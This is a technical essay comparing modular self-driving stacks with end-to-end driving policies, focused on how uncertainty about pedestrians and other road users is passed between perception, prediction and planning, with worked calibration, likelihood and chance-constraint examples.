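# Passing Uncertainty Through Modular Autonomy Stacks Compared with End-to-End Policies

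## Modular stacks, end-to-end policies and the meaning of uncertainty

An autonomy stack is the software that turns sensor readings into motion in a self-driving car or robot. The two main designs are modular stacks and end-to-end policies. A modular stack splits the task into modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, connected by interfaces. An interface is the data one module passes to the next, such as a list of bounding boxes with positions, speeds and classes. An end-to-end policy is one jointly trained network that turns sensor data into a planned trajectory or a control command.

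Modular stacks and end-to-end policies both have to act while it is still uncertain what objects are around the vehicle and what those objects will do next. A modular stack can pass that uncertainty from module to module or drop it along the way, while an end-to-end policy keeps any uncertainty it represents inside the network. Developers disagree about which is safer, partly because they conflate two different questions.

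### A pedestrian at the kerb

Suppose a car must detect a pedestrian standing near the kerb at night. We first consider a car running Autoware, an open-source driving stack with published interfaces. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes a neural network in version 2.0.0 that searches the laser scanner's point cloud for objects and gives each candidate a score. The default network keeps candidates that score at least 0.35. If the pedestrian wears dark clothes and reflects few laser points, she might score only 0.31, and the detector would discard her without passing her score to later modules. A second detector, which groups laser points into clusters, may still detect her, but a filter keeps only clusters on mapped lanes.

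The person's detection score of 0.41 is high enough for the detection to reach the tracker. The tracker matches detections from frame to frame, gives her an ID, estimates her velocity and publishes the result ten times a second. The forecaster then uses the map to predict possible paths for her.

Autoware's *Perception* lists what the planner receives about her: a probability that the object exists, a probability for each class, a position, velocity and acceleration, each with a covariance (a measure of spread, defined below), and several predicted paths, each with a confidence. This is more than most planners get. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, notes that detection modules typically output only a box and a class label, which is a point estimate, a single best value with no statement of how wrong it may be. But each predicted path in Autoware's format is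 a list of exact poses, so the forecaster can give "she crosses" a confidence of 0.3 but has no field for how widely the crossing paths might scatter. The planner can also ignore the uncertainty it receives and use only the likeliest class and the central position.

The planner sends the controller a sequence of positions, speeds and accelerations, as Autoware's *Planning* specifies. No probabilities are passed beyond the planner. The controller follows the trajectory, and Autoware's command gate sends the resulting control and gear commands to the vehicle. Uncertainty about the pedestrian therefore affects the vehicle's motion only if the planner has already chosen a lower speed or left more room because of it.

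An end-to-end policy would handle the same scene differently. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a small open one with 68 million parameters. Its inputs are the current front-camera image, the image from one second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, a few points along the route. An encoder compresses the images into 64 tokens (lists of numbers that together represent the scene from above), and a planner uses the tokens to produce a trajectory. The planner needs no ID, box or existence probability for the pedestrian. Any effect she has on the trajectory comes through some pattern in the 64 tokens. No cut-off removes her at 0.31, so weak evidence of her can still affect the trajectory, depending on how the policy was trained.

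Training also determines what a network does when several actions are reasonable. A network that learns by minimising the distance to recorded human driving will average its output when more than one answer is correct. At a fork, as KE:SAI point out, the averaged path runs between the lanes. If half the recorded drivers stopped for the pedestrian and half swung wide, the average is to slow a little and swing a little, which may be worse than either. KE:SAI therefore use a diffusion planner, which builds a trajectory out of random noise and can in principle learn all the valid options and commit to one. The spread of trajectories the planner could have produced then represents its uncertainty, but that spread is not visible when the car draws only one trajectory and drives it.

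### From separate modules to a single network

Few current systems fit either description exactly, though Autoware's default stack comes close to the modular one. According to Autoware's *Architecture roadmap*, the rule-based stack remains the default in version 2.0.0, with a learned planner as an option at launch. Even the learned planner takes as input a list of tracked objects that a person could read.

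One step closer to end-to-end, developers keep the modules but train them together, so that errors in the final plan adjust the perception layers too. The research system UniAD established this design in 2023, feeding perception features into a planning head; *MOJITO* (2026) criticises it and its successors because information still flows only one way. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is the obvious commercial example. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that exchange learned embeddings (vectors whose meaning the network learns in training) and a training signal that runs through the whole model. The model also produces objects, semantic attributes and a road graph in readable form. A slide by Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, shows the parts: a sensor-fusion encoder, a vision-language model for driving, and a decoder that outputs driving actions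 and predictions for other road users.

A single network with readable side outputs sits further along the range. Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 Super, announced in August 2026, is a vision-language-action model (VLA), an end-to-end policy built on a language model that can output written reasons as well as actions. It has 34 billion parameters, which Nvidia reduces to about 2 billion for use in a car, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report on an industry summit in Japan.

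The far end of the range is a single network without such outputs. The Japanese company Turing told the same summit that it drives city streets with one model that takes input from seven cameras and handles both path prediction and control. Its technology chief also argued for using language as an intermediate representation, which would move Turing back towards Nvidia's position. KE:SAI's policy is also near the border between designs with and without such outputs, because its developers use boxes and labelled scene maps to train the encoder but do not feed them to the planner.

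Sources classify the same systems differently. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies Tesla's and Wayve's systems as modular end-to-end designs. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, write that a single neural network replaced Tesla's entire driving stack in 2024, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes Wayve as training one transformer for the whole task. Outsiders can hardly determine which description fits without seeing the code.

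Accounts of where the industry stood in 2026 conflict for a similar reason. In January, *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* described modular stacks as still the predominant design in deployment. In March, Nebot and Berrio Perez called end-to-end learning an increasingly dominant commercial strategy. In September, a PwC consultant at the Japanese summit said the mainstream of development was a hybrid, with rules for safety constraints and an end-to-end network for judging the situation. The first claim is about vehicles already in service and the other two are about what companies were choosing to build, so all three can be roughly right.

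Waymo argued against both extremes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). It called a stack of many small specialised modules unmaintainable at scale and warned of "black box failures" in pure end-to-end networks. Waymo executive Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo was describing its rivals there, but by late 2026 the debate was mostly about how much structure to keep inside a learned system and what independent checks to put around it.

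### Kinds of doubt, and how to score them

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or real randomness and would remain even with more training data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned and could be reduced with more data. Suppose a forecaster's training data include five pedestrians in reflective ponchos standing at a kerb, two of whom stepped out. Its best estimate of the crossing rate is 40 percent, but the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent. After 1,000 cases, 400 of them crossing, the plausible range shrinks to about 37 to 43 percent. This reduction is in epistemic uncertainty. Whether a particular pedestrian will cross is still uncertain even when the rate is well estimated, and that uncertainty is aleatoric. The line between the two depends on the sensors, since a better camera might reduce the aleatoric part by showing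 which way the pedestrian is looking.

For quantities such as position, engineers usually describe doubt with a Gaussian, the bell curve, which has a centre and a spread. In two dimensions a covariance matrix gives the spread. If the standard deviation of the pedestrian's position is 0.3 m across the road and 0.8 m along it, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the matrix is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & 0.12 \\ 0.12 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

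The diagonal of the covariance matrix holds the squared standard deviations, and the other entries show how much the errors vary together. Suppose the best estimate puts her 1 m outside the lane. If the standard deviation across the road is 0.3 m, the chance that she is already in the lane is about 0.04 percent, but if it is 0.8 m, the chance is about 11 percent. A planner that receives only the best estimate cannot distinguish the two cases.

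A single Gaussian cannot describe a choice between two distinct outcomes. Two seconds from now, the pedestrian will either be standing 1 m outside the lane (probability 0.7) or be 2 m inside it (0.3). A mixture of Gaussians represents these outcomes as two weighted Gaussians. If each has a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the mixture puts about 30 percent of the probability in the lane. Its mean is 10 cm outside the lane edge, where she will almost certainly not be. A single Gaussian with the same mean and variance puts 47 percent of the probability in the lane and peaks at that unlikely position. The same averaging problem arose for KE:SAI at the fork, but there it affected the car's own path rather than another road user's.

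Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, define the forecaster's job accordingly, as producing a probability distribution over future states from a short history of observations:

$$p(\hat{s}_{t+1,\,t+T_f}) = f(o_{t-T_h,\,t})$$

Here $o$ is what the system observed over the last $T_h$ seconds, $\hat{s}$ the predicted states over the next $T_f$ seconds, and $f$ the model.

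To score a distribution against what then happened, researchers often use negative log-likelihood: minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. If she steps out, a forecaster that gave this 0.3 scores 1.20, and one that gave it 0.01 scores 4.61. For a position with a one-dimensional Gaussian the formula is

$$\mathrm{NLL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

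where $e$ is the error and $\sigma$ the stated standard deviation. With an error of 0.6 m, a stated $\sigma$ of 0.3 m scores 1.71, a $\sigma$ of 0.6 m scores 0.91, and a $\sigma$ of 3 m scores 2.04. The measure penalises overconfidence and vagueness alike.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right. Of all the detections with confidence 0.8, about 80 percent should be real objects. (A raw detector score such as Autoware's 0.35 carries that meaning only if somebody has checked.) Expected calibration error sorts the outputs into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps weighted by bin size. Take 1,000 detections:

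| Confidence | Detections | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.04, which looks low. But suppose that 500 of the detections in the top row came from daytime, with 480 correct, and 100 from night, with 60 correct. The row still shows no gap, even though the detector is right only 60 percent of the time at night when its stated confidence is 90 percent. A low average error can therefore hide poor calibration in the conditions a particular pedestrian is in. Good calibration also doesn't make a forecast useful by itself. In a city where 30 percent of pedestrians step out, a forecaster that assigns 30 percent to every pedestrian has an expected calibration error of zero, but its forecasts don't distinguish those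 who will step out from those who won't.

### Replayed roads and responsive ones

The cheapest way to test a driving system is open-loop, on recorded data. The system proposes a trajectory, and the tester measures its distance from the one the human driver took, called the displacement error. If the two trajectories are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 m apart after one, two and three seconds, the average displacement error (ADE) is 0.6 m and the final displacement error (FDE) is 1.1 m. Researchers score forecasts of other road users the same way. Neither ADE nor FDE accounts for the direction of the error, so a plan that deviates towards a pedestrian can score the same as one that deviates away from her.

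In a closed-loop test, the system's own actions change what it meets next. Waymo compare open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. This difference matters a lot for policies that learn by imitation. Winter, Vivekanandan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* that a policy that copies human actions can drift into situations the human data did not cover, and its errors then compound. A replay puts the car back on the human's path at every step, so the drift never builds up. KE:SAI describe a related failure. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a policy can predict future speed fairly well by extrapolating current speed, but such a policy brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. Its displacement error on an uneventful recording would still look acceptable.

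Wang and colleagues observe that benchmarks for forecasting modules usually assume noise-free input from perception, and a better forecaster does not necessarily make a better vehicle. Lower displacement error is therefore weak evidence of safety for both modular stacks and end-to-end policies.

### Handling doubt, and being able to check

Debates about the two designs tend to merge the question of which handles uncertainty better with the question of which makes failures easier to oversee and audit. The pedestrian example shows that the answers can differ. A modular stack that discarded her detection at a score of 0.31 handled uncertainty badly, but an engineer who logged the raw detector scores could find the fault in an afternoon. An end-to-end policy that slowed down on the same faint evidence handled it well, though perhaps nobody could establish whether it slowed for her or for a shadow.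 *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) criticizes driving networks without language for offering no principled way to inspect their internal reasoning. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* likewise calls monolithic networks difficult to debug and validate, but neither criticism concerns how well such networks drive.

Oversight also differs from audit. Oversight means noticing and correcting failures during operation, while audit means establishing, before approval or afterwards, what the system does and why. A supervising driver has only a second or two to react, and a screen of detected pedestrians with one plainly missing could be enough to make that driver brake, even if the planner never uses what the screen shows. The same screen could mislead an investigator months later, who needs to know what actually caused the car's movements. Autoware's planner publishes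 "planning factors", which give the reason a module stops, slows or turns the vehicle. These could serve both purposes if someone stores them.

Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said in remarks quoted by Understanding AI that Tesla had used explicit modules because they were "so much easier to debug", but stopped using them because "codifying human values was really difficult".

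## The case for modules that pass their uncertainty forward

Separate modules are easier to debug, and a module with a defined output can also report how far wrong that output may be, so that the next module can allow for it. McAllister, Gal and colleagues made this case in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017). They cited a fatal crash in which a car's perception software confused the white side of a trailer with the bright sky, and the mistake carried through to the motion planner. They argued that improving each module separately would not be enough, because errors that are tolerable in isolation can add up along the pipeline. Instead, they proposed that every module should take probability distributions as input and produce them as output. Perception should make no hard decisions, and the only unavoidable one comes at the end, when the car has to steer and brake by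 definite amounts.

Their example is an oncoming car about to turn across the vehicle's path. Perception detects the car but misses its flashing indicator and doesn't place it in the turning lane. If perception passes on only its top answers, the forecaster receives nothing that suggests a turn. Suppose instead that perception makes the same wrong best guess but also passes on a 40 percent chance that the car is in the turning lane. If 90 percent of cars in that lane turn, and 2 percent of other cars do, the forecaster calculates a 37 percent chance of a turn, and a sensible planner waits.

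Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) argued in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* that explicit class probabilities also help engineers examine a forecaster. Their forecaster, HAICU, receives a probability for every class an object might belong to, so an engineer can change those probabilities and see how the predictions change. In one street scene, they made every road user's class completely uncertain, and the predicted paths spread out. They then labelled every road user a pedestrian with full certainty, and HAICU predicted that the cars would move at walking pace. They pointed out that such tests are hard to run on networks that go straight from sensor data to predictions, because those networks hold class probabilities only implicitly. The advantage is real but limited, because an engineer can vary only what the interface includes, and the results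 describe the forecaster's behaviour, not the whole car's.

Engineers can train modules together and still have them pass their uncertainty forward. McAllister and colleagues favoured training the whole pipeline jointly, with readable outputs at each stage.

### Where the doubt gets lost

Autoware's 0.35 cut-off for detections is a typical example of how a stack discards uncertainty. Most detectors also apply non-maximum suppression, which deletes overlapping boxes and keeps the one with the highest score. Wang and colleagues note that most forecasting models treat the objects that remain as certain to exist. They call the probability that an object exists a key but underexplored source of uncertainty. McAllister and colleagues had already sketched a way to use it. The forecaster would map how likely each patch of road is to be occupied, weighting each object's contribution by its probability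 of existing and blurring it by the uncertainty in its position. The detector discarded the pedestrian at the kerb because her score was only 0.31. If that score were a calibrated probability, and she had a 30 percent chance of being in the lane two seconds later, she would add about 9 percent to the lane's occupancy, instead of the zero she adds after the cut-off.

A second loss happens at classification, where perception models usually compute a full set of class probabilities but pass only the top class to the forecaster. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues found that in a large dataset from Lyft's self-driving programme, the top class changed during observation for 2.1 percent of road users. In one case, a pedestrian waiting to cross right beside the car was classified as a car. Smoothing the classes with a majority vote over half a second corrected only 1 to 3 percent of the switches, so most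 of these errors last.

The Lyft data also had a more basic problem. Nearly all its class probabilities were close to 0 or 1, even where the class was wrong, so they gave a forecaster little uncertainty to use. The team therefore released a new dataset of 1,637 ten-second scenes from Tokyo that kept the raw class probabilities. On these scenes, HAICU's average displacement error over three seconds was 0.65 m, against 0.75 m for Trajectron++, an established forecaster that treats the class as certain. A version of HAICU that received only the top class reached 0.69 m, so more than half the improvement came from other design changes, mainly sharing one network across all classes. The full probabilities accounted for the rest and also improved the average negative log-likelihood from −0.23 to −0.35. On the Lyft data, the two versions of HAICU performed almost identically.

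Tracking also loses information. When two people pass each other, the tracker has to decide which new detection continues which track, and it normally keeps only one pairing. *Towards Robust Human Trajectory Prediction in Raw Videos* (Yu and Zhou, 2021) showed that tracking errors can severely damage forecasts. *Trajectory Forecasting from Detection with Uncertainty-Aware Motion Encoding* (2022) avoided committing to one pairing by replacing the tracker with learned scores for how well detections in different frames match, and its forecasts improved.

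Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, keep the tracker and compute how unsure the pairing is. Each candidate detection $k$ gets a weight $w_k$ according to how well it fits the track, and the law of total variance combines the candidates:

$$\Sigma_{\text{total}} = \sum_k w_k \Sigma_k + \sum_k w_k (\mu_k - \mu)(\mu_k - \mu)^\top$$

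The first sum is the ordinary position error of the detections, and the second is how far apart the candidates lie. Suppose two candidates are 2 m apart with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. A tracker that commits to the first candidate reports a standard deviation of 0.3 m. Along the line between the candidates, the formula gives a variance of 0.09 + 0.96 = 1.05, or a standard deviation of about 1 m, so the forecaster receives an uncertainty that includes the doubt about which candidate is correct. In tests with real tracker output from two surveillance-video datasets, the method improved both the accuracy of the forecasts and the trade-off between reliable and narrow distributions.

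Even when the pairing is right, the forecaster usually gets only the mean of the estimated position, although many trackers are built on Kalman filters or their relatives, which must compute a covariance at every step. The planner may then discard more uncertainty by planning only around the most likely future. If the forecaster gives 0.7 to "she stays on the kerb" and 0.3 to "she crosses", such a planner ignores the crossing. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction and Application in Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the planner every predicted future together with its weight, since a less likely path may be the one that matters for safety.

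The hardest case is an object that perception misses altogether. Every repair described so far attaches a number to a detection, but an undetected pedestrian has no bounding box, and therefore no position covariance or class probabilities. The planner receives the same input as it would for an empty road. Da Silva Martins and colleagues explicitly leave missing observations out of their method. The trailer was a related failure, because software that classifies a trailer as sky with high confidence has almost no uncertainty to pass on.

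McAllister and colleagues proposed estimating epistemic uncertainty inside the perception network, for example by running it several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the outputs disagree. In their example, a depth-estimation network misjudged the transparent window of a red car but also gave high uncertainty there. An uncertainty map covers the whole image and doesn't depend on the detector drawing a box, so it could in principle warn about something the detector missed, though one hand-picked example doesn't show how often it would. Wang and colleagues suggest passing rich perception features to the forecaster instead of a list of objects, which would help with missed detections but make the interface less readable.

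### When the best guess is good enough

Engineers had a respectable reason for passing on only the mean. In control theory, certainty equivalence is the result that, for some problems, acting on the best estimate as though it were exact is optimal. It holds when the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t, \qquad \text{cost} = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \left( x_t^\top Q\, x_t + u_t^\top R\, u_t \right)$$

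Here $x$ is the state, $u$ the control, $w$ the noise, and $Q$ and $R$ set the penalties on deviations and control effort. The best control is $u_t = -K\hat{x}_t$, where $\hat{x}_t$ is the estimated state and $K$ is the same matrix that would be optimal if the state were known exactly.

The reason is visible in one dimension. If the true position $x$ has mean $\hat{x}$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the controller aims for a position $a$, then

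$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x-a)^2\right] = (\hat{x}-a)^2 + \sigma^2$$

The uncertainty adds a constant that does not depend on $a$. Keeping a car in the middle of its lane is roughly this kind of problem. If the car is an estimated 20 cm off centre, it should steer back by the same amount whether the standard deviation is 5 cm or 15 cm.

Collisions have a different cost. Passing a pedestrian with 10 cm to spare costs almost nothing, and passing 10 cm closer than that may kill her. If contact occurs below a distance $d$, and the distance has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of contact is

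$$P(\text{contact}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The spread now sits inside the function, and the car's choice of path or speed changes how much it matters. Certainty equivalence fails for another reason too. In the linear problem no manoeuvre improves the estimate, whereas a real car can edge forward for a better view or slow down to gain time for more measurements.

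A planner can take the probability into account with a chance constraint, a rule that keeps the estimated probability of collision below a set limit $\delta$. Among the plans that satisfy the limit it picks the one that is quickest or most comfortable. For a single Gaussian distance the rule becomes a required margin:

$$\mu \;\ge\; d + z_{1-\delta}\,\sigma$$

With a limit of 5 percent, $z_{1-\delta}$ is 1.645, so every extra metre of standard deviation costs 1.645 m of room.

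Suppose a pedestrian is estimated to be 2.5 m from the car's centre line when the car passes, and contact occurs below 1.5 m. Three planners apply the same 5 percent limit with different information. The first receives only the point estimate. The second also receives the forecaster's error, which has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The third receives both the forecaster's error and the perception error, which has a standard deviation of 1.0 m. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so the combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1.0^2} \approx 1.12$ m.

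| Uncertainty received | Standard deviation | Chance of contact | Distance required | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No conflict | 1.5 m | Keep speed |
| Forecast error | 0.5 m | 2.3% | 2.32 m | Keep speed |
| Forecast and perception error | 1.12 m | 18.6% | 3.34 m | Slow down |

The second planner uses a probabilistic forecast and enforces a limit on risk, but it still underestimates that risk by a factor of eight because the forecaster treats the pedestrian's current position as exact. If the stated errors are right, 1,000 such encounters at unchanged speed and course would lead to about 186 contacts, while the second planner's estimate is 23. The third planner's decision depends on the accuracy of the 1.0 m perception error it received. If the error were 0.3 m, the chance of contact would be 4.3 percent and there would have been no need to slow.

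The arithmetic shows why passing uncertainty forward could matter. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) examines whether doing so actually makes a car drive better in closed-loop tests.

### Getting a forecaster to use the variance

The table assumes that a forecaster widens its predictions when perception is less certain, but learned forecasters do not do this automatically. In *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting*, Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021) tried to explain why and fix it. They partly attribute two fatal crashes, the one with the trailer and Uber's in 2018, to the assumption that perception is exact.

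They argue that adding the tracker's covariance to the forecaster's input would not, alone, make the output any less narrow, because training maximises the log-probability the network gives to the position where the road user actually went. For any single example, the best prediction is an infinitely narrow spike on that position. If the network's central prediction is exactly right, cutting its predicted standard deviation from 0.3 m to 0.03 m raises the log-probability by 2.3 in one dimension.

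Log-likelihood penalises overconfidence only on examples the network can't predict closely. With unlimited data, the network would score best by stating a spread that matches its actual errors. But a flexible network trained on a finite set can fit many of its examples closely, and stating a narrow spread improves its score on those. The penalty appears on new data, where an error of 0.6 m with a stated standard deviation of 0.03 m gives a negative log-likelihood of about 197, compared with 0.91 if the stated standard deviation were 0.6 m.

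Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues therefore added a second term to the training objective. Leaving out some terms that concern the network's internal variables, the network maximises

$$\log p(y) \;-\; D_B\big(p,\; \mathcal{N}(y, \hat{\Sigma})\big)$$

where $y$ is the recorded future position, $\hat{\Sigma}$ is the tracker's covariance for that position, and $D_B$ is the Bhattacharyya distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For two Gaussians with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1, \Sigma_2$, and with $\bar{\Sigma}$ as the average of the two covariances, it is

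$$D_B = \tfrac{1}{8}(\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top \bar{\Sigma}^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\det\bar{\Sigma}}{\sqrt{\det\Sigma_1\,\det\Sigma_2}}$$

The Bhattacharyya distance is zero only when the distributions are identical, so a spike no longer gets a perfect score. The team also tried two alternatives. The Hellinger distance often reached its maximum of 1, where it gives the network nothing to learn from, and a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence behaved similarly but took longer to compute. The Bhattacharyya distance penalizes a prediction equally for being too narrow or too wide by the same factor. If the tracker's standard deviation is 0.3 m, predictions of 0.03 m and 3 m both incur a penalty of 0.81. Practitioners may well want to penalize the narrow prediction more for driving, and the paper leaves that choice to them.

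The first experiments used simulated particles with controlled uncertainty. A model trained only on large covariances still produced suitably narrow predictions when the input covariances were small, which suggests that it was using the covariances it received. The next tests used recorded pedestrians and vehicles, with Kalman filters run on the true positions to imitate perception. The last and most realistic test ran an actual detector and tracker on raw laser data from nuScenes, a public driving dataset from Boston and Singapore.

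To measure calibration they counted how often the true position fell within one, two and three standard deviations of the prediction. In two dimensions a calibrated Gaussian should contain about 39, 86 and 99 percent of outcomes. Adding their reported gaps to those figures gives these results for vehicles, three seconds ahead, in the realistic test:

| Model | Within 1σ | Within 2σ | Within 3σ | Final displacement error |
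|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect calibration | 39% | 86% | 99% | – |
| Trajectron++ | 4% | 15% | 21% | 3.66 m |
| Distance term only | 66% | 87% | 95% | 3.13 m |
| Both terms | 36% | 55% | 67% | 3.09 m |

Trajectron++ was badly overconfident. Four out of five vehicles ended up outside the region that should have held nearly all of them. The combined method did much better, and its final error was more than half a metre smaller. It also had the best log-likelihood one and two seconds ahead, though Trajectron++ had scored best on that measure on the cleaner data.

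Trajectron++, which ignores the quality of its input, became far less reliable when it was tested on real perception instead of filtered true positions. The share of outcomes within two standard deviations fell from 45 percent to 15. The combined method, which receives and uses information about input quality, hardly changed, going from 57 percent to 55.

Accuracy did not improve everywhere. On the pedestrian data, the final error after 4.8 seconds was 1.16 m for the combined method and 1.13 m for Trajectron++. That increase is small compared with the gain in coverage within two standard deviations, which rose from 27 to 68 percent.

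Still, a planner that enforced a strict limit on collision risk could not safely rely on the combined method's uncertainty estimates, because a third of vehicles fell outside the region meant to hold 99 percent. The method remains overconfident in the tails, which matter most for rare, serious events. The training objective may be partly responsible. As the predicted standard deviation around a correct position shrinks towards zero, the penalty grows only half as fast as the reward, so the new term weakens the incentive to be narrow without removing it. The model trained on the distance term alone was better calibrated in the tails, and its final error was nearly as small. But its predictions strayed out of lanes and across pavements, and its error one second ahead was 1.00 m, compared with 0.78 m for the combined method.

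The comparison also lacks a separate model that receives the covariance but keeps the old objective. The claim that the extra input is insufficient rests mainly on the argument about likelihood. That argument is good, but the experiment would have been easy to run.

### What it costs to carry uncertainty along

Passing a few extra numbers across an interface takes little computation. HAICU has only 117,389 parameters, and in the busiest Tokyo scene, with 75 road users, it needed less computation than one pass of a standard image-recognition network. Richer forms of uncertainty can take much more. If perception passes on 50 samples, meaning complete alternative versions of the scene, and prediction generates 50 futures for each, the planner has 2,500 scenes to consider several times a second. McAllister and colleagues judged sampling to be of limited use in real time for this reason, and called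 an efficient representation of perception's epistemic uncertainty an open problem.

Estimating epistemic uncertainty takes a lot of resources. Shao and colleagues use an ensemble, training several copies of the forecaster from different random starting points and on different random draws from the training data. They treat disagreement among the copies as a sign that a situation is unfamiliar, and their planner receives all the predictions. *Mimir* (2025), a paper on an end-to-end driving system, argues that ensembles take far more resources to deploy because several models must be trained. McAllister and colleagues worried that uncertainties from ensembles can't necessarily be combined meaningfully along a pipeline.

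Most methods that need little computation assume a single Gaussian, which can again peak in an unlikely place, such as between the two candidates in the tracking example. The covariance can also be a rough proxy. Da Silva Martins and colleagues derive theirs from the size of the detection box and the detector's confidence, and say that it is not a calibrated estimate. If a planner treats such a number as a true standard deviation, the collision probability it computes is not calibrated either.

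Interfaces also tend to drop correlations, which can make a stack overconfident even when every individual distribution is right. Suppose the third planner's perception module takes ten measurements of the pedestrian, each with an error of 1.0 m. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 0.32 m, the chance of contact is 4.5 percent, and the car keeps its speed. But tracking errors persist from one moment to the next, as Da Silva Martins and colleagues stress, so they train their forecaster on simulated errors that drift. If all ten measurements share the same error, averaging doesn't reduce it, and the chance of contact is still 18.6 percent.

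Forecasting each road user separately also loses the correlations between them. For example, two cars meet at a narrow gap, and each has a 50 percent chance of going first. If the planner treats their separate forecasts as independent, it assigns a 25 percent chance to both going and a 25 percent chance to neither going, though both outcomes may be unrealistic. Wang and colleagues describe joint forecasts as a remedy, but these need a workable way to define the possible patterns for a whole scene.

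The planner can also become too cautious as it accounts for risk over time. If it limits risk to 5 percent at each moment, the risk over the whole manoeuvre can be higher. To guarantee a total of at most 5 percent over ten time steps, without assuming how the risks are related, it has to limit each step to 0.5 percent. In the pedestrian example, that raises the required distance from 3.34 m to 4.38 m, which on many streets means stopping.

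The shape of the region a car must avoid can make a planner more cautious still. In Shah and colleagues' planner, this region is an ellipse that contains the other road user with a chosen probability, enlarged by the size of both vehicles. For the pedestrian, with equal uncertainty in all directions and a 95 percent ellipse, the required distance would be 4.24 m. The actual chance of contact at that distance is about 0.7 percent, so the nominal 5 percent limit is about seven times stricter than it looks. The planner must also satisfy the limit for every predicted behaviour, however unlikely. The earlier method the team started from was even more cautious because it used larger, simplified keep-out regions. They found that with several road users around, it drove too timidly or could find no permissible plan.

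McAllister and colleagues warned that, in the extreme case, forecasts that ignore how other road users react to the car can give every part of the road a non-negligible probability of being occupied 3 to 10 seconds ahead. A planner that minimised only collision risk would then never move. They proposed predicting other road users' behaviour jointly with the car's own decisions, since a driver who sees the car coming will usually leave it some room.

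*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) proposes being selective about uncertainty instead. Its method samples plausible versions of the scene and estimates how much the planner's cost would fall if the true version were known. If the best plan is the same in every version, the uncertainty has no practical importance, however large it is. A metre of uncertainty in a pedestrian's position matters a great deal when the pedestrian is 2.5 m from the centre line and hardly at all at 10 m.

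## The case for one jointly trained policy

Engineers who build a modular stack have to decide in advance which uncertainties each interface will carry. Supporters of end-to-end policies doubt that anyone can do this well and would leave the decision to training. In a 2025 conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Ashok Elluswamy of Tesla called the interface between perception and planning "very ill-defined" and lossy, and said it was "really hard" to propagate uncertainties through the entire system. In a February 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, he added that modular systems have "very leaky abstractions". In a June 2026 talk with the same title, he conceded that engineers can technically put probability distributions on the interfaces, "but I don't think in practice it works very well". McAllister and colleagues had proposed using such distributions.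 Elluswamy's objection is an engineer's judgement rather than a measured result.

All three talks include a clip of a large puddle on a two-way road. The car can drive through it or go round it in the oncoming lane, which is sensible only because the road ahead is empty and visible for a long way. A list of detected objects would be empty here, but it would also be empty just before a blind bend that hides a lorry. An engineer could add a field for how much of the oncoming lane the sensors cover, but the next scene would need another field. Elluswamy's other example is chickens at the roadside. He asked his February audience whether Tesla was supposed to build a chicken leg detector, since the chickens' leg movements show whether they mean to cross.

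Wayve, a British company that sells driving software to carmakers, makes a similar argument in *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke et al., 2021), which says that "hand-crafted interfaces limit the effectiveness of data". The paper describes perception algorithms as already very good and the hand-written description of the scene as the weak point. Its example is a pedestrian walking a bicycle. Passing class probabilities forward would not obviously help, because "50 percent pedestrian, 50 percent cyclist" expresses doubt between two categories when neither fits. The paper also argues that a separate forecaster will always be somewhat wrong, since other road users respond to the car's decisions.

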